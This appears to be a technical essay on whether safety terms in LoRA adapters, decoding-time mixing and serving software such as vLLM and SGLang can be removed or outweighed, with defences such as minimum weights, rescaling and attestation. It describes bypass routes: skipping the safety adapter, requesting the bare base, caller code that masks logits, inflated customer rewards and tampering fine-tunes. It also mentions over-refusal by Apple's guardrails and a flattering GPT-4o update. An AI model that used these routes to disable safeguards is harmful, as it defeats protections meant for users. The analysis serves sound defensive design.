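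Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. At r = 16, an adapter for all 128 matrices has about 16.8 million weights and takes up 34 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The base model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, about 400 times as much. An adapter with r = 64 that also covered the larger feed-forward matrices would take up about 320 megabytes. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*, a guide to software that runs models on server clusters, lists 50 to 500 megabytes of GPU memory as typical for an adapter.

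Reward mixing with three small adapters on one 7-billion-parameter base takes about 13.6 gigabytes, compared with 40 for three full models. Shi and colleagues used sets of adapters in multi-objective decoding because of this saving.

BA is only a correction to the base model. It takes in numbers from the base's earlier layers and adjusts numbers that later layers use. The adapter file may load on another base of the same shape, but that base is a poor substitute because the corrections were fitted to different weights. The Swiss-Knife adapters, for example, were fitted to a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra fine-tuning already merged in, so they would fit the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B less well.

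The base model, however, runs without the adapter. This is convenient for most uses of adapters, but it means that a user who has the base can remove a safety term stored in the adapter by not loading it. The table shows the results of the removal test for four ways of dividing the files.

| Arrangement | Who has the base | Can a user remove the safety term? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider publishes a base and a separate safety adapter | Everyone | Yes, by not loading the adapter |
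| The provider merges the safety adapter into the base and publishes the result | Everyone has the merged version | Only if the unmerged base or the adapter is also available |
| The user supplies a preference adapter, and the provider keeps the base and safety adapter | The provider | Only if the server accepts requests that skip the safety adapter |
| A customer trains an adapter on a hosted service that keeps the file | The provider | The customer can skip its own adapter but not a term the provider enforces |

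### A separate safety adapter with a public base

A user who downloads the base model and the safety adapter can run the base model alone or with other adapters, without involving the provider. The arrangement therefore fails the removal test, however well the safety adapter works. A licence could require people to use the safety adapter, but nothing in the files would enforce that requirement.

Swiss-Knife shows how little effort it takes to remove the safety term. The system scores each adapter against the bare base model, so anyone who runs it as designed already has that model in memory. Removing the term also makes the system faster. Karmakar and colleagues measured 4.83 tokens per second with one adapter, more than twice the speed with three.

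In their experiments, though, removal barely changed the output. They tested each weight vector on 120 prompts, 40 for each objective, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The safety score is one minus the average of the judge's toxicity and harmfulness ratings.

| Weights (helpful, honest, harmless) | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.955 | 0.799 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 0.962 | 0.821 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.965 | 0.787 |
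| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.960 | 0.801 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.973 | 0.799 |

The harmlessness weight is zero in the first three rows, and two of those rows have higher safety scores than the equal mix. The bare base model scored 0.975 on average, higher than any of them. The adapters only choose among candidate steps drafted by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which already has safety training, so there may have been few dangerous candidates to reject. Most of the prompts also weren't about harm. Removing the harmlessness adapter would presumably matter more if the drafting model had less safety training or the prompts were more dangerous.

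A provider can discourage users from removing the safety term by training one adapter for both helpfulness and safety, so that a user who leaves the adapter out loses the helpfulness too. But the user still has the base model and can train a new adapter for helpfulness alone, which takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

### A safety adapter merged before release

To merge an adapter, the provider computes W + BA once for each matrix and publishes the result as an ordinary model. A user who has only this file has no separate safety component to leave out. They also can't recover W, because subtracting any guess at BA gives a matrix that could have been the base.

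Merging a safety adapter into its base model hinders removal only if the unmerged base is private. If the base is public, the user can download it instead of undoing the merge. The right base is often easy to find because model listings tend to name it. For instance, the server software vLLM can show an adapter's base in a "parent" field. A provider also can't take back a base it has already published, so merging the adapter into a later release doesn't affect existing copies of the earlier one.

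The adapter file needs the same protection, because someone with the merged model and the adapter can compute W′ − BA and recover the base, apart from small rounding errors. A provider also reveals more about a private base by publishing several merged versions of it than by publishing one, because the versions all share that base.

Suppose the provider publishes a base W and later merges two adapters into it, giving weights W + B_hA_h + B_sA_s, where h stands for helpfulness and s for safety. Going back to W removes both corrections. To remove only the safety term, the user would need the helpfulness adapter as a separate file or would have to train a replacement. Merging therefore protects the provider's work on helpfulness, but the user can still run W, a less useful model without the safety term.

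### A user's adapter on the provider's server

A provider can instead keep the base model and safety adapter on its server and let users upload adapters for tone, length or subject matter. An uploaded adapter doesn't work without the base model, so the user can't run the mixture elsewhere without the safety adapter. If the server returns no base-model log-probabilities, the user can't compute the unmixed result either, and the interface is the only remaining way to remove the safety term.

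The provider can combine the adapters by running the base model twice at each step, once with each adapter, and multiplying the two distributions. The user's adapter then affects the safety model's probabilities only through the text written so far. Alternatively, the provider can add both corrections to the same matrices and run the model once, which needs about half the computing. But the user's adapter then changes the safety adapter's inputs, so even at full strength the safety adapter can have less effect than the provider measured in testing. For adapters from strangers, running the base model twice seems worth the extra computing, although the provider would also need to limit how much a user's adapter can influence the result.

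Common serving software wasn't designed to make one adapter compulsory. With the open-source program vLLM, the operator starts the server with a base model and any number of adapters, and the server lists them all, including the base, as available models (vLLM, *LoRA Adapters*). The caller picks one by name in each request. If the safety term is one of these adapters, a caller can remove it by requesting the base model.

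An operator can prevent this by placing a gateway in front of vLLM that sets the model name. Another option is to merge the safety adapter into the base before starting the server. Users then can't request the unmerged base because it isn't on the server. It also doesn't matter much if the server's listing describes how the provider made the merged file, since users never receive that file. After merging, however, the provider can no longer adjust the safety weight between requests.

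vLLM does have one feature that applies adapters automatically. Some models that handle speech or images come with adapters that they need whenever such input is present, and the operator can register these as defaults. But vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, and if a request contains two kinds of input that each have a default, it applies neither. The defaults also work only for some kinds of request. This is reasonable for a speech adapter, where the worst outcome is a poor transcription. A compulsory safety adapter would have to work the other way round, with the server rejecting any request to which it couldn't apply the adapter.

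### Loading adapters at run time

vLLM can also load and unload adapters while it is running. The operator has to switch this on, after which a request to a management address on the server can add an adapter, remove one, or replace one with a new file under the same name. With certain plug-ins, merely asking for an unfamiliar adapter makes the server look for it in a local folder or download it from an approved list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

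The operator decides whether to allow adapter loading, but once it is on, anyone who can reach the management address may be able to use it. vLLM's guide warns operators not to use the feature in production except in an isolated and fully trusted environment. An earlier version explained more directly that users might take part in managing the adapters. NVIDIA similarly tells operators of Dynamo, its software for running models across many machines, to keep the management port on a trusted administrative network.

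Developers sometimes replace an adapter under the same name during training, when they want a running server to pick up new weights every few minutes. This is risky if the server holds a safety adapter, because whoever can replace the file decides what the safety term does, and applications will keep requesting it by the old name. A provider that accepts uploads would be safer with a separate service that checks each file and loads it for the customer.

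### Hosted tuning at OpenAI and Google

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends training examples and the provider trains and runs the tuned model. Google's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes the company's design for its cloud platform. Google stores each customer's adapter in a separate area on its own servers. When a request arrives, the system sends the adapter and the prompt to the shared base model, which stays in place and uses the adapter for that request only. Only the customer can use the adapter, and they can delete it at any time.

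Google still offers hosted tuning and keeps extending it. Supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026, with the tuned models running on Google's endpoints, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows that a finished job gives the customer a model name and an address for requests. Customers need the cloud platform for this because the simpler Gemini API lost its last tunable model in May 2025. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* reported this in November 2025 and said the company planned to bring tuning back.

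Google's reinforcement tuning option closely resembles reward mixing. The customer can supply up to 16 reward functions and give each a weight, and Google Cloud trains a LoRA adapter to increase the combined score. A reward function can be a simple text match, a rubric that Gemini applies, the customer's own code or a service the customer hosts. A customer could make one of them a safety score. But the weights apply during training, so the finished adapter has a fixed balance, and changing that balance requires another training job.

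OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning in three steps, according to its *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. On October 14, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, and their tuned versions will stop working then too. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will be able to use the result for little more than a week. The shutdown also removes two of the older models that still return log-probabilities.

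On a hosted service, who can remove the safety term depends on who added it. Suppose a hospital tunes GPT-4.1 to decline questions about drug doses. The hospital can remove that caution by calling the untuned GPT-4.1, but a patient using the hospital's application can't, because the application chooses the model. If OpenAI added a safety term on the server, the hospital couldn't remove it by calling either model. The hospital's training might make the tuned model less careful, but OpenAI's term would still apply at full weight.

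OpenAI can also remove the hospital's safety term, and will do so in January by shutting down the base model, GPT-4.1. The hospital can keep its training examples and tune another model on them, but it has no adapter file to move. Even if OpenAI handed one over, it would be useless without GPT-4.1.

### Services that let customers keep the weights

Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers a training service called Tinker that works mainly with open-weight models. At launch these were Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified* in *Deeplearning.AI*'s newsletter. Customers write the training program, Tinker runs it on the company's machines, and customers can download the resulting weights. *Downloading Weights*, an older Thinking Machines guide, describes the download as an archive containing the LoRA weights and their configuration. According to the current guide, *Manage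 Checkpoints*, customers first export the weights and then choose between an adapter to use with the base model and a single merged model.

A customer who trains a safety adapter this way on an open-weight model can run the base model with or without it, and so can anyone who receives the adapter and downloads the same base. Merging the adapter into the base with Tinker does not stop people from running the model without it, because the base is already public.

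A customer who trains an adapter on Tinker can share it with other Tinker users, later stop sharing it, or set a date on which Tinker deletes it. Thinking Machines also describes a command that uploads the adapter to Hugging Face, where it stays private unless the customer makes it public. None of these controls affects copies that someone has already downloaded.

Google follows both practices on the same platform. A customer who tunes Gemini gets an address to send requests to. For open-weight models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Llama 4 Scout, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* explains that the platform writes the tuned files to the customer's storage, and the customer can run them elsewhere. Withholding those files would protect little, since anyone can already get the base model. Customers have to run tuned Gemini models on Google's servers because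 the base model is private.

### Adapters on Apple devices

An operating system can control access to a base model even when the model is stored on the user's own phone or laptop. Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps use an on-device language model, which Apple (2025) described as having about 3 billion parameters. For the version 26 operating systems, developers could train adapters for this model with an Apple toolkit and include them in their apps. They didn't need permission to train an adapter or test it locally, but Apple required them to request an entitlement before deploying one.

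In a released app, Apple's software loaded the base model, added the adapter and applied its own guardrails. A third-party guide, *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, lists a function that takes both the adapter and a guardrail setting. The developer could choose among Apple's settings but couldn't use the framework to run the base model without Apple's software. If that software had also mixed in a safety term, an app could have removed it only if one of the settings allowed it.

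Apple controlled what apps could do on customers' devices, but it gave developers more access for training adapters. The toolkit came with model assets matched to one version of the system model, and it ran on Macs or on Linux machines with a suitable GPU. Training an adapter requires running the base model, so those assets must have been enough to run at least a version of Apple's model. Linux machines don't have the Apple operating system that applies the guardrails, so developers could presumably generate text without them there.

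Apple has since dropped the feature. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked about a version for OS 27 and was told that adapters were no longer supported. The reply appears to come from Apple staff and doesn't give a reason. Adapters were a burden to maintain because developers had to retrain them for each new version of the system model.

Apple's guardrails remain in place. In an October 2026 post on Apple's *Foundation Models* forum, a developer reports refusals involving Wikipedia articles about shipwrecks and dive sites, including the SS Thistlegorm. Apple has a more permissive setting for the on-device model when an app is transforming existing text, and the developer asks for the same option on the larger model that Apple runs on its servers. Without it, developers using the server model are limited to what the default guardrails allow.

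### Sealed hardware and encrypted files

A provider might try to protect the safety adapter by encrypting it or by running it only on hardware that the user can't inspect. As with any safety model that a provider withholds, this can prevent users from giving the adapter a negative weight, but not from removing it. A user with a readable copy of the base model can ignore the adapter and run the base model alone.

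Encryption keys don't help with this either. Google lets customers protect a tuned Gemini model with a key they manage themselves, and a customer can make the model unusable by withdrawing the key. That is useful against leaks, but someone who held the key to a safety adapter could only disable the adapter, not make anyone use it.

To make the safety term compulsory on a user's machine, the provider would have to seal the base model as well. The usual check is attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of the software it has started and another computer verifies the record. The provider could distribute the base model encrypted and release the key only to a chip whose attestation shows it is running the approved mixing step. The user would then have no more control over the model than with a closed API, despite owning the machine.

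Distributing the base model only inside sealed software would give up much of what people want from a downloadable model. Users couldn't inspect the parameters or run them on ordinary hardware, and they could train adapters only if the software offered a way to do so. The protection would also fail if one person extracted a readable copy of the base and shared it, because every later user could then run it without the safety term.

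The same approach is easier on a provider's own servers. To protect users' data, Google's Private AI Compute processes personal data in the cloud only on servers that have passed attestation. A provider could use similar checks to prove to customers that its servers apply a safety term. The signed record would have to cover the weight vector as well as the code, since the same program could run with the safety weight set to zero.

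A provider could also avoid special hardware by publishing most of the base model and keeping a few of its layers on a server. The user's copy wouldn't work alone, and the server could apply the safety term whenever it ran the missing layers. However, generating each token would require contacting the server, and a user with enough computing power could try to train replacements for the missing layers.

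## Open weights: the user runs the mixing step

An ordinary open-weight release includes every layer and does not require a sealed chip, so anyone can download the parameters, choose the software that runs them and control how the logits become the next token. This meets the first condition of the removal test, because the user can run the other components without the provider's mixing step.

### Leaving out a separate safety term

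Suppose a developer publishes a base model, a small safety model and a program that mixes the two. A user who doesn't want the safety term can delete the call to the safety model, or run the base model in another program. This requires no training or secret key, and the user doesn't have to download the safety model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* about safety tools outside the model in general, including guard models (separate classifiers that check prompts or replies). They think publishing such tools alongside open weights can be very valuable, but that the tools are "trivial for users with access to the model to disable".

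Such components are optional in common serving software. In vLLM, a logits processor is code that changes the logits before sampling. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the person who starts the server can name a processor in the start-up command, and without that option the model runs unmodified. vLLM also automatically loads any processor that an installed package registers. A developer could therefore ship a safety term as a package that takes effect on installation. This would help with people who keep the defaults, but the base model has no check that the package is installed.

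Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, offer users a reason to keep the safety model, which is that it speeds up generation. In one of their set-ups, a safety-tuned model of 1.1 billion parameters drafts several tokens, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model checks them all in one pass. The system scores each candidate token x as

F(x) = P_large(x) + α · (P_small(x) − P_large(x))

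where α sets how much the small model counts. This averages the two models' probabilities, unlike the product rule. The system also tracks how often the combined distribution accepts the small model's drafts. When it usually does, the candidates are mostly tokens that both models rank highly. When it often doesn't, which suggests a harmful request, the system considers the top tokens of either model, so a refusal stays possible even if the large model rates it as very unlikely.

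Setting α = 0 removes the small model from the formula, but it still influences the list of candidates. Running the large model alone removes that influence too. Speed is only a weak incentive to keep the small model, because a user can get a similar speedup by drafting with an ordinary small model and using the large one to select the output.

### Safety training and attempts to protect it

Safety training changes the base model's parameters, so its effects apply in whatever program the user chooses and last until someone alters the model. Altering the model takes training data or technical skill, and usually some computing power.

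However, only one person has to do the work, because other users can download the modified model instead of the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes harder, but so far it achieves little. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that researchers had hardened. Tampering could make every model comply with harmful requests while it kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. One defence reduced the worst result somewhat, but it also cut the model's accuracy on that test from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Another lowered one model's harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately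 weakened attempt, but the scores stayed at 0.82 or above against full-strength attempts.

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them sufficiently laborious. Even if developers fully succeeded, they would protect only the base model, and the user could still remove a separate safety term from the mix.

Tuning can also weaken trained-in safety by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A separate safety term has an advantage here because tuning the base model doesn't change the safety model. A company that adapts an open model to its own customer service records could add a safety term to make up for the caution lost in tuning, if it wants that caution.

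### What open-weight developers do before release

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The user then has no component to switch off and would have to teach the model the missing material. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and doesn't give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Safety terms are largely meant to limit those tendencies, so filtering is a poor substitute for them.

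The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found general training had also made the model better at exploiting software vulnerabilities. It removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. On Moonshot's own benchmark, a version trained with the security-related data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released model. The released model failed twice as often, but it is still substantially better at exploiting vulnerabilities than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

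Moonshot also says that, as a principle, it doesn't want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models because it rests on an internal benchmark.

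This approach relies on what is in the parameters and on how far ahead the closed models are, not on users running an extra safety component. That seems realistic for a file that anyone can download.

Companies that serve their own models can rely on more than the safety term. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release so that a single failure matters less. Only some of these safeguards still apply when a user downloads the weights and runs the model.

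| Safeguard | Does it come with the weights? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Training on the missing material |
| Safety training | Yes | Altering the model |
| Safety term in a mixing step | Only as a separate component | Not calling it |
| Guard model | Only as a separate component | Not calling it |
| Monitoring and account bans | No | Running the model outside the provider's service |

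US and UK government agencies found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, the trade publication TechInformed reported in August 2026. In the same evaluation, the agencies tested American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions run with them on.

Kimi K3 complied with requests but was less capable than the strongest comparison models. It ran arbitrary code in none of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while those models did so in 20 on average. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from that one benchmark.

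### Three months behind the closed models

That difference in ability is becoming less important because open-weight models keep improving. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. For each open-weight model, he finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability.

| Model on December 3, 2026 | Score | Days behind |
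|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight) | 323 | 177 |

The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By this measure, no closed model that had been public for three months by that date matched K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's principle therefore holds only for cyber capability, if at all.

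Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons cover released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Even if a closed provider makes its safety term compulsory, an open-weight model of similar general ability will probably be available within a few months, and its users can leave out any separate safety term. Leaving it out matters more on a model this capable than on the small models used in most removal experiments.

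Providers also can't withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. A provider that finds its safety term too weak can raise the term's weight for every customer at once if it runs the mixing step on its own server, but with open weights it can only publish a better safety model and hope that people install it.

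### Open-weight models on a host's server

Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so the weights alone would need eighteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. A small safety model or an adapter is therefore a more practical way to add a safety term than a second fully tuned copy of the model.

Most users of these models will therefore send requests to a host, a company that runs open-weight models for paying customers. The host runs the mixing step, as the provider of a closed API does, so its customers can remove a safety term only if the interface allows it.

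Customers whose host applies the safety term may be able to switch to another host that offers the same base model without it. Switching is often easy because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format. Customers with enough hardware can also run the model themselves. A closed provider's customers have neither option, since nobody else has the base model.

The host's safety term still matters to people who don't choose the host, such as pupils using a school's homework assistant. The school may well have picked the host because of the safety term.

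Hiding the base model's log-probabilities achieves less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a customer can get the unmixed distribution from another copy of the same weights.

### Who can supply logit-processing code

A host that wants to enforce a safety term must decide whether to let customers run their own code between the model and the sampler. The two main open-source serving programs handle this differently.

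In vLLM, only the operator can supply logits processors, because the server loads them when it starts and nobody can add one for an individual request. Each processor receives the logits for the whole vocabulary and can read the tokens so far, which is most of what a mixing step needs. Callers can send arguments with a request, but whoever wrote the processor decides what they do.

In vLLM's example, the processor stays off unless a request includes a particular argument, and the guide recommends an off switch unless the author wants the processor to act on every request. If a host copied the example for a safety term, callers could remove the term by leaving out the argument. To prevent this, the processor has to apply the term to every request and ignore or reject any argument that would turn it off.

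SGLang, another open-source serving program, lets a caller include a small Python program in a request, which the server then runs on the logits, as SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* shows. The operator must first enable this option, which SGLang's *Server Arguments* lists as "disabled by default for security".

With the option on, a host could hardly guarantee that its safety term affects the output. SGLang's own example sets every token's logit except one to minus infinity. Such code can overwrite the result of the mixing step if it runs afterward. If it runs first, no finite safety score can bring back a token that the caller has ruled out.

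NVIDIA's products enable custom logits processing the same way as the inference engines they run on. *Custom Logits Processing*, a guide to NVIDIA's NIM software, instructs the operator to install the code at start-up, as in vLLM. *Logits Processing*, from the documentation for NVIDIA's Dynamo, describes the same switch for SGLang.

| Serving software | Can callers send code? | Can callers send arguments to the operator's code? |
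|---|---|---|
| vLLM | No | Yes, if the code reads them |
| NVIDIA NIM | No | Yes, if the code reads them |
| SGLang, default settings | No | Not through this feature |
| SGLang, option enabled | Yes | Callers send their own code and its parameters |

These are the software's rules, but each host chooses its own settings and can modify the program. A customer who relies on a mandatory safety term should ask the host which code runs on the logits and whether a request can change that code.

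### Benefits of running the mix oneself

Users who run the mixing step can also confirm that the safety term is in the sum, read its weight, and compare replies with and without it. Customers of a closed API have to trust the provider on all of this. Most of what researchers know about removing safety terms comes from open models, because measuring the effect of a zero or negative weight requires control over the mix. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

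Open weights also let users be stricter than the developer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng's method uses a separate safety model to make a large model safer without changing its parameters. The two models can come from different developers if they share a vocabulary. For Vicuna, which has little safety training, they found that this could work better than tuning the model itself for safety. A children's charity could use this method to add a small, cautious model to an open-weight chatbot without asking the chatbot's developer.

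When Wang, Zhu and Cheng increased α to make the large model more cautious, without switching between the two ways of choosing candidates, it became much worse at school-level mathematics. With a small α, it gained too little safety. The charity would have to test the balance on its own conversations, which open weights allow it to do.

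## Mixing on the server so that the safety term stays in force

Users with open weights can add a safety term, but nobody can make them keep it. A provider that wants the term to apply to every request has to keep the base model private and run the mixing step on its own server. This keeps the term in the sum, but other terms may still outweigh it.

Suppose a company hosts a private model with a safety reward and lets customers attach their own reward models, perhaps for a brand's tone or directness. The company could protect its safety term in several ways, each with a different guarantee.

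### A minimum weight

The simplest rule is to reject any request that sets the safety weight below a minimum value. The safety score then always enters the sum with at least that weight, though it may not change the result.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to comply with a dangerous request or refuse it. The safety reward scores refusing 2 points above complying and has a minimum weight of 1. A customer then adds a reward, also with a weight of 1, that scores complying 6 points above refusing.

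| What the server adds to the base model | Which option leads | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward alone | Refusing, by 2 | 88% |
| Safety reward and the customer's reward | Complying, by 4 | 2% |
| Safety reward and the customer's reward, clipped to a range of 1 | Refusing, by 1 | 73% |

In the second row the customer has obeyed the rule, yet the model complies almost every time. Capping the customer's weight doesn't help by itself, because multiplying a reward by six before uploading it has the same effect as multiplying its weight by six. The server also has to limit the scores. In the last row it clips them so that the highest and lowest differ by at most 1, and the safety term then outweighs the customer's reward.

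The base model's own preference matters too. In the earlier example, the base model was seven times as likely to comply as to refuse, which is a lead of 1.95 points. With that base model, complying would still lead by 0.95 after clipping, and the safety weight would have to rise to about 1.5 before refusing drew level. For any one choice, safety wins only if

safety weight × safety gap > base model's lead + customer's weight × customer's range

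The provider sets both weights and the customer's range. It can measure the safety gap and the base model's lead on test prompts, but it can't know them for a prompt it has never seen. A minimum weight with clipping therefore limits what a customer can change, but doesn't ensure that the model refuses.

Clipping each token's reward leaves another gap, because a customer's reward clipped to a range of 1 can still add 10 points to a continuation's lead over ten tokens. The safety reward also adds up, but it may not drop until the text is plainly harmful. A server that mixes token by token should therefore also cap the customer's total reward over the whole reply.

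Research on training suggests another approach. *GDPO* (2026) reports that a model trained on several rewards often concentrates on the easiest one, and that even very unequal weights may not correct this. The paper proposes giving one reward only when another has passed a threshold. Models trained this way did better on the prioritised objective than models trained with a larger weight on it.

A server could use the same rule during decoding and count the customer's reward only for candidates that the safety model rates as safe enough. Complying would then get none of the customer's 6 points, and refusing would keep its lead of 2. The evidence for the rule comes from training, where a model can adapt to it over many steps, so a provider would need to test the rule again during decoding.

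### Rescaling the rewards

Rewards can differ in scale by accident, even when no customer is trying to outweigh the safety term. Karmakar and colleagues prove that, without a correction, an adapter's influence on the ranking of candidates is proportional to its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. DPO training doesn't control that spread. They measured the standard deviation of the scores for each of the three adapters in Swiss-Knife.

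| Adapter | Typical spread | Share of influence at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.0050 | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness | 0.0035 | 39.0% |
| Honesty | 0.0008 | 8.9% |

Honesty had a third of the weight but less than a tenth of the influence. Swiss-Knife corrects this by rescaling each adapter's scores at every step. It subtracts their average over the seven candidates and divides by their spread, so each adapter's influence equals its weight. *MO-GRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to training. It proves that if K rewards are uncorrelated, rescaling them separately gives each one a correlation of 1/√K with the training signal, or about 0.58 for three rewards.

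Karmakar and colleagues then switched off the rescaling and repeated the test on 60 prompts with seven weight vectors. Quality fell from 0.79 to 0.60 and honesty from 0.66 to 0.41, while safety stayed about the same (0.963 with rescaling and 0.971 without). Safety did not drop because its adapter happened to have the widest spread. With the honesty adapter's spread, a minimum weight of one third would have given the safety adapter less than a tenth of the influence.

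The experiment probably overstates the effect of unequal spreads. Switching off the rescaling also made the tournament ratings far outweigh the adapter scores in the final choice, and the results don't separate the two effects.

The main comparison kept the rescaling on and used all 120 prompts. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so it is low if any one of them is low.

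| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Bare model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-N | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

A provider that judged these systems by safety alone would choose the least useful one, multi-objective decoding. It has the best safety score, but it refused 66.6% of the prompts when only a third of them tested harmlessness. Swiss-Knife refused 27.5% and the bare model 29.9%.

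Changing the weights made as little difference as removing the harmlessness adapter. Swiss-Knife's combined score varied by 0.028 across the seven weight vectors, and the bare model's score varied by 0.030 even though that model ignores the weights. A minimum weight would have had almost no effect here, even with rescaling.

Rescaling limits the effect of an inflated customer reward. With only two candidates, a gap of 6 and a gap of 2 become the same size after rescaling. The example above is then a tie at equal weights, and the refusal scores higher whenever safety has the larger weight. With seven candidates, no two rescaled scores can differ by more than about 3.7, however far apart the original scores are.

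However, a rescaled safety score is only relative. The least dangerous of seven dangerous candidates still gets a high score, and when all seven are harmless, rescaling magnifies trivial differences, which may then override quality. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes picks mildly harmful text when it should have deflected the request, and they suggest excluding candidates above a fixed harmfulness threshold before the final choice.

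### A limit on average harm

A provider can also set a limit on harm and let the server work out the weight. Chittepu and colleagues do this with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, which scores each reply as its helpfulness reward r minus a penalty λ times its cost c. Lower costs mean safer text. The provider finds λ before it deploys the system:

1. It chooses a limit on the average cost.
2. It has the base model write 20 replies to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, then scores all 40,000 for reward and cost.
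3. It tries a value of λ and estimates the average cost at that penalty. It doesn't need new replies for this, because it can give each existing reply a weight of exp((r − λc)/β) when averaging.
4. If the estimate is above the limit, it tries a larger λ, and if the estimate is below, a smaller one. Each trial halves the range that remains.

This search works because raising the penalty never raises the estimated cost. The slope of the average cost is minus the variance of the cost divided by β, and a variance is never negative. To allow for real prompts that differ from the calibration set, Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and use a value near the top of the results. The resampling takes about two minutes.

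They tested a series of limits on Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the best of 20 replies each time.

| Limit on average cost | Penalty λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None works | – |

The system met every achievable limit. But at the loosest limit the penalty was zero, because the model's replies already met that limit without it. A server that relied on this method alone could therefore remove its own safety term. A provider that also wants protection on prompts unlike the calibration set should set a minimum penalty.

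Near the strict end, the penalty rises more than tenfold for a small gain in safety. Ranking can't go further, because it can only choose among replies that the base model writes. Meeting the limit doesn't imply a fixed level of safety, because the limit can differ between models. Chittepu and colleagues set it at −4 for Llama and at a much looser 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, whose replies had higher cost scores to begin with.

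The limit also applies only to the average cost. Ninety replies with a cost of −5 and ten much worse ones with a cost of +5 average −4. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures.

A customer's own reward would throw off the calibration, since λ balances cost against one particular reward. The provider would have to score the stored replies with the customer's reward and search for λ again. That is quick enough to do whenever a customer registers a new component, but not for every request.

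By the Beaver models' scores, the calibrated system was more helpful than SafeDPO, a model retrained for safety, and about as harmless. Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 2.0 made the replies less helpful and only slightly more harmless. Safe RLHF, which also retrains the model, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The decoding method avoids retraining but has to write and score 20 replies for each one it sends.

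The exact link between the penalty and the limit holds only for ranking whole replies. In token-by-token decoding, the same λ is a reasonable guess. The three token-level methods in the comparison were less helpful than the untreated model.

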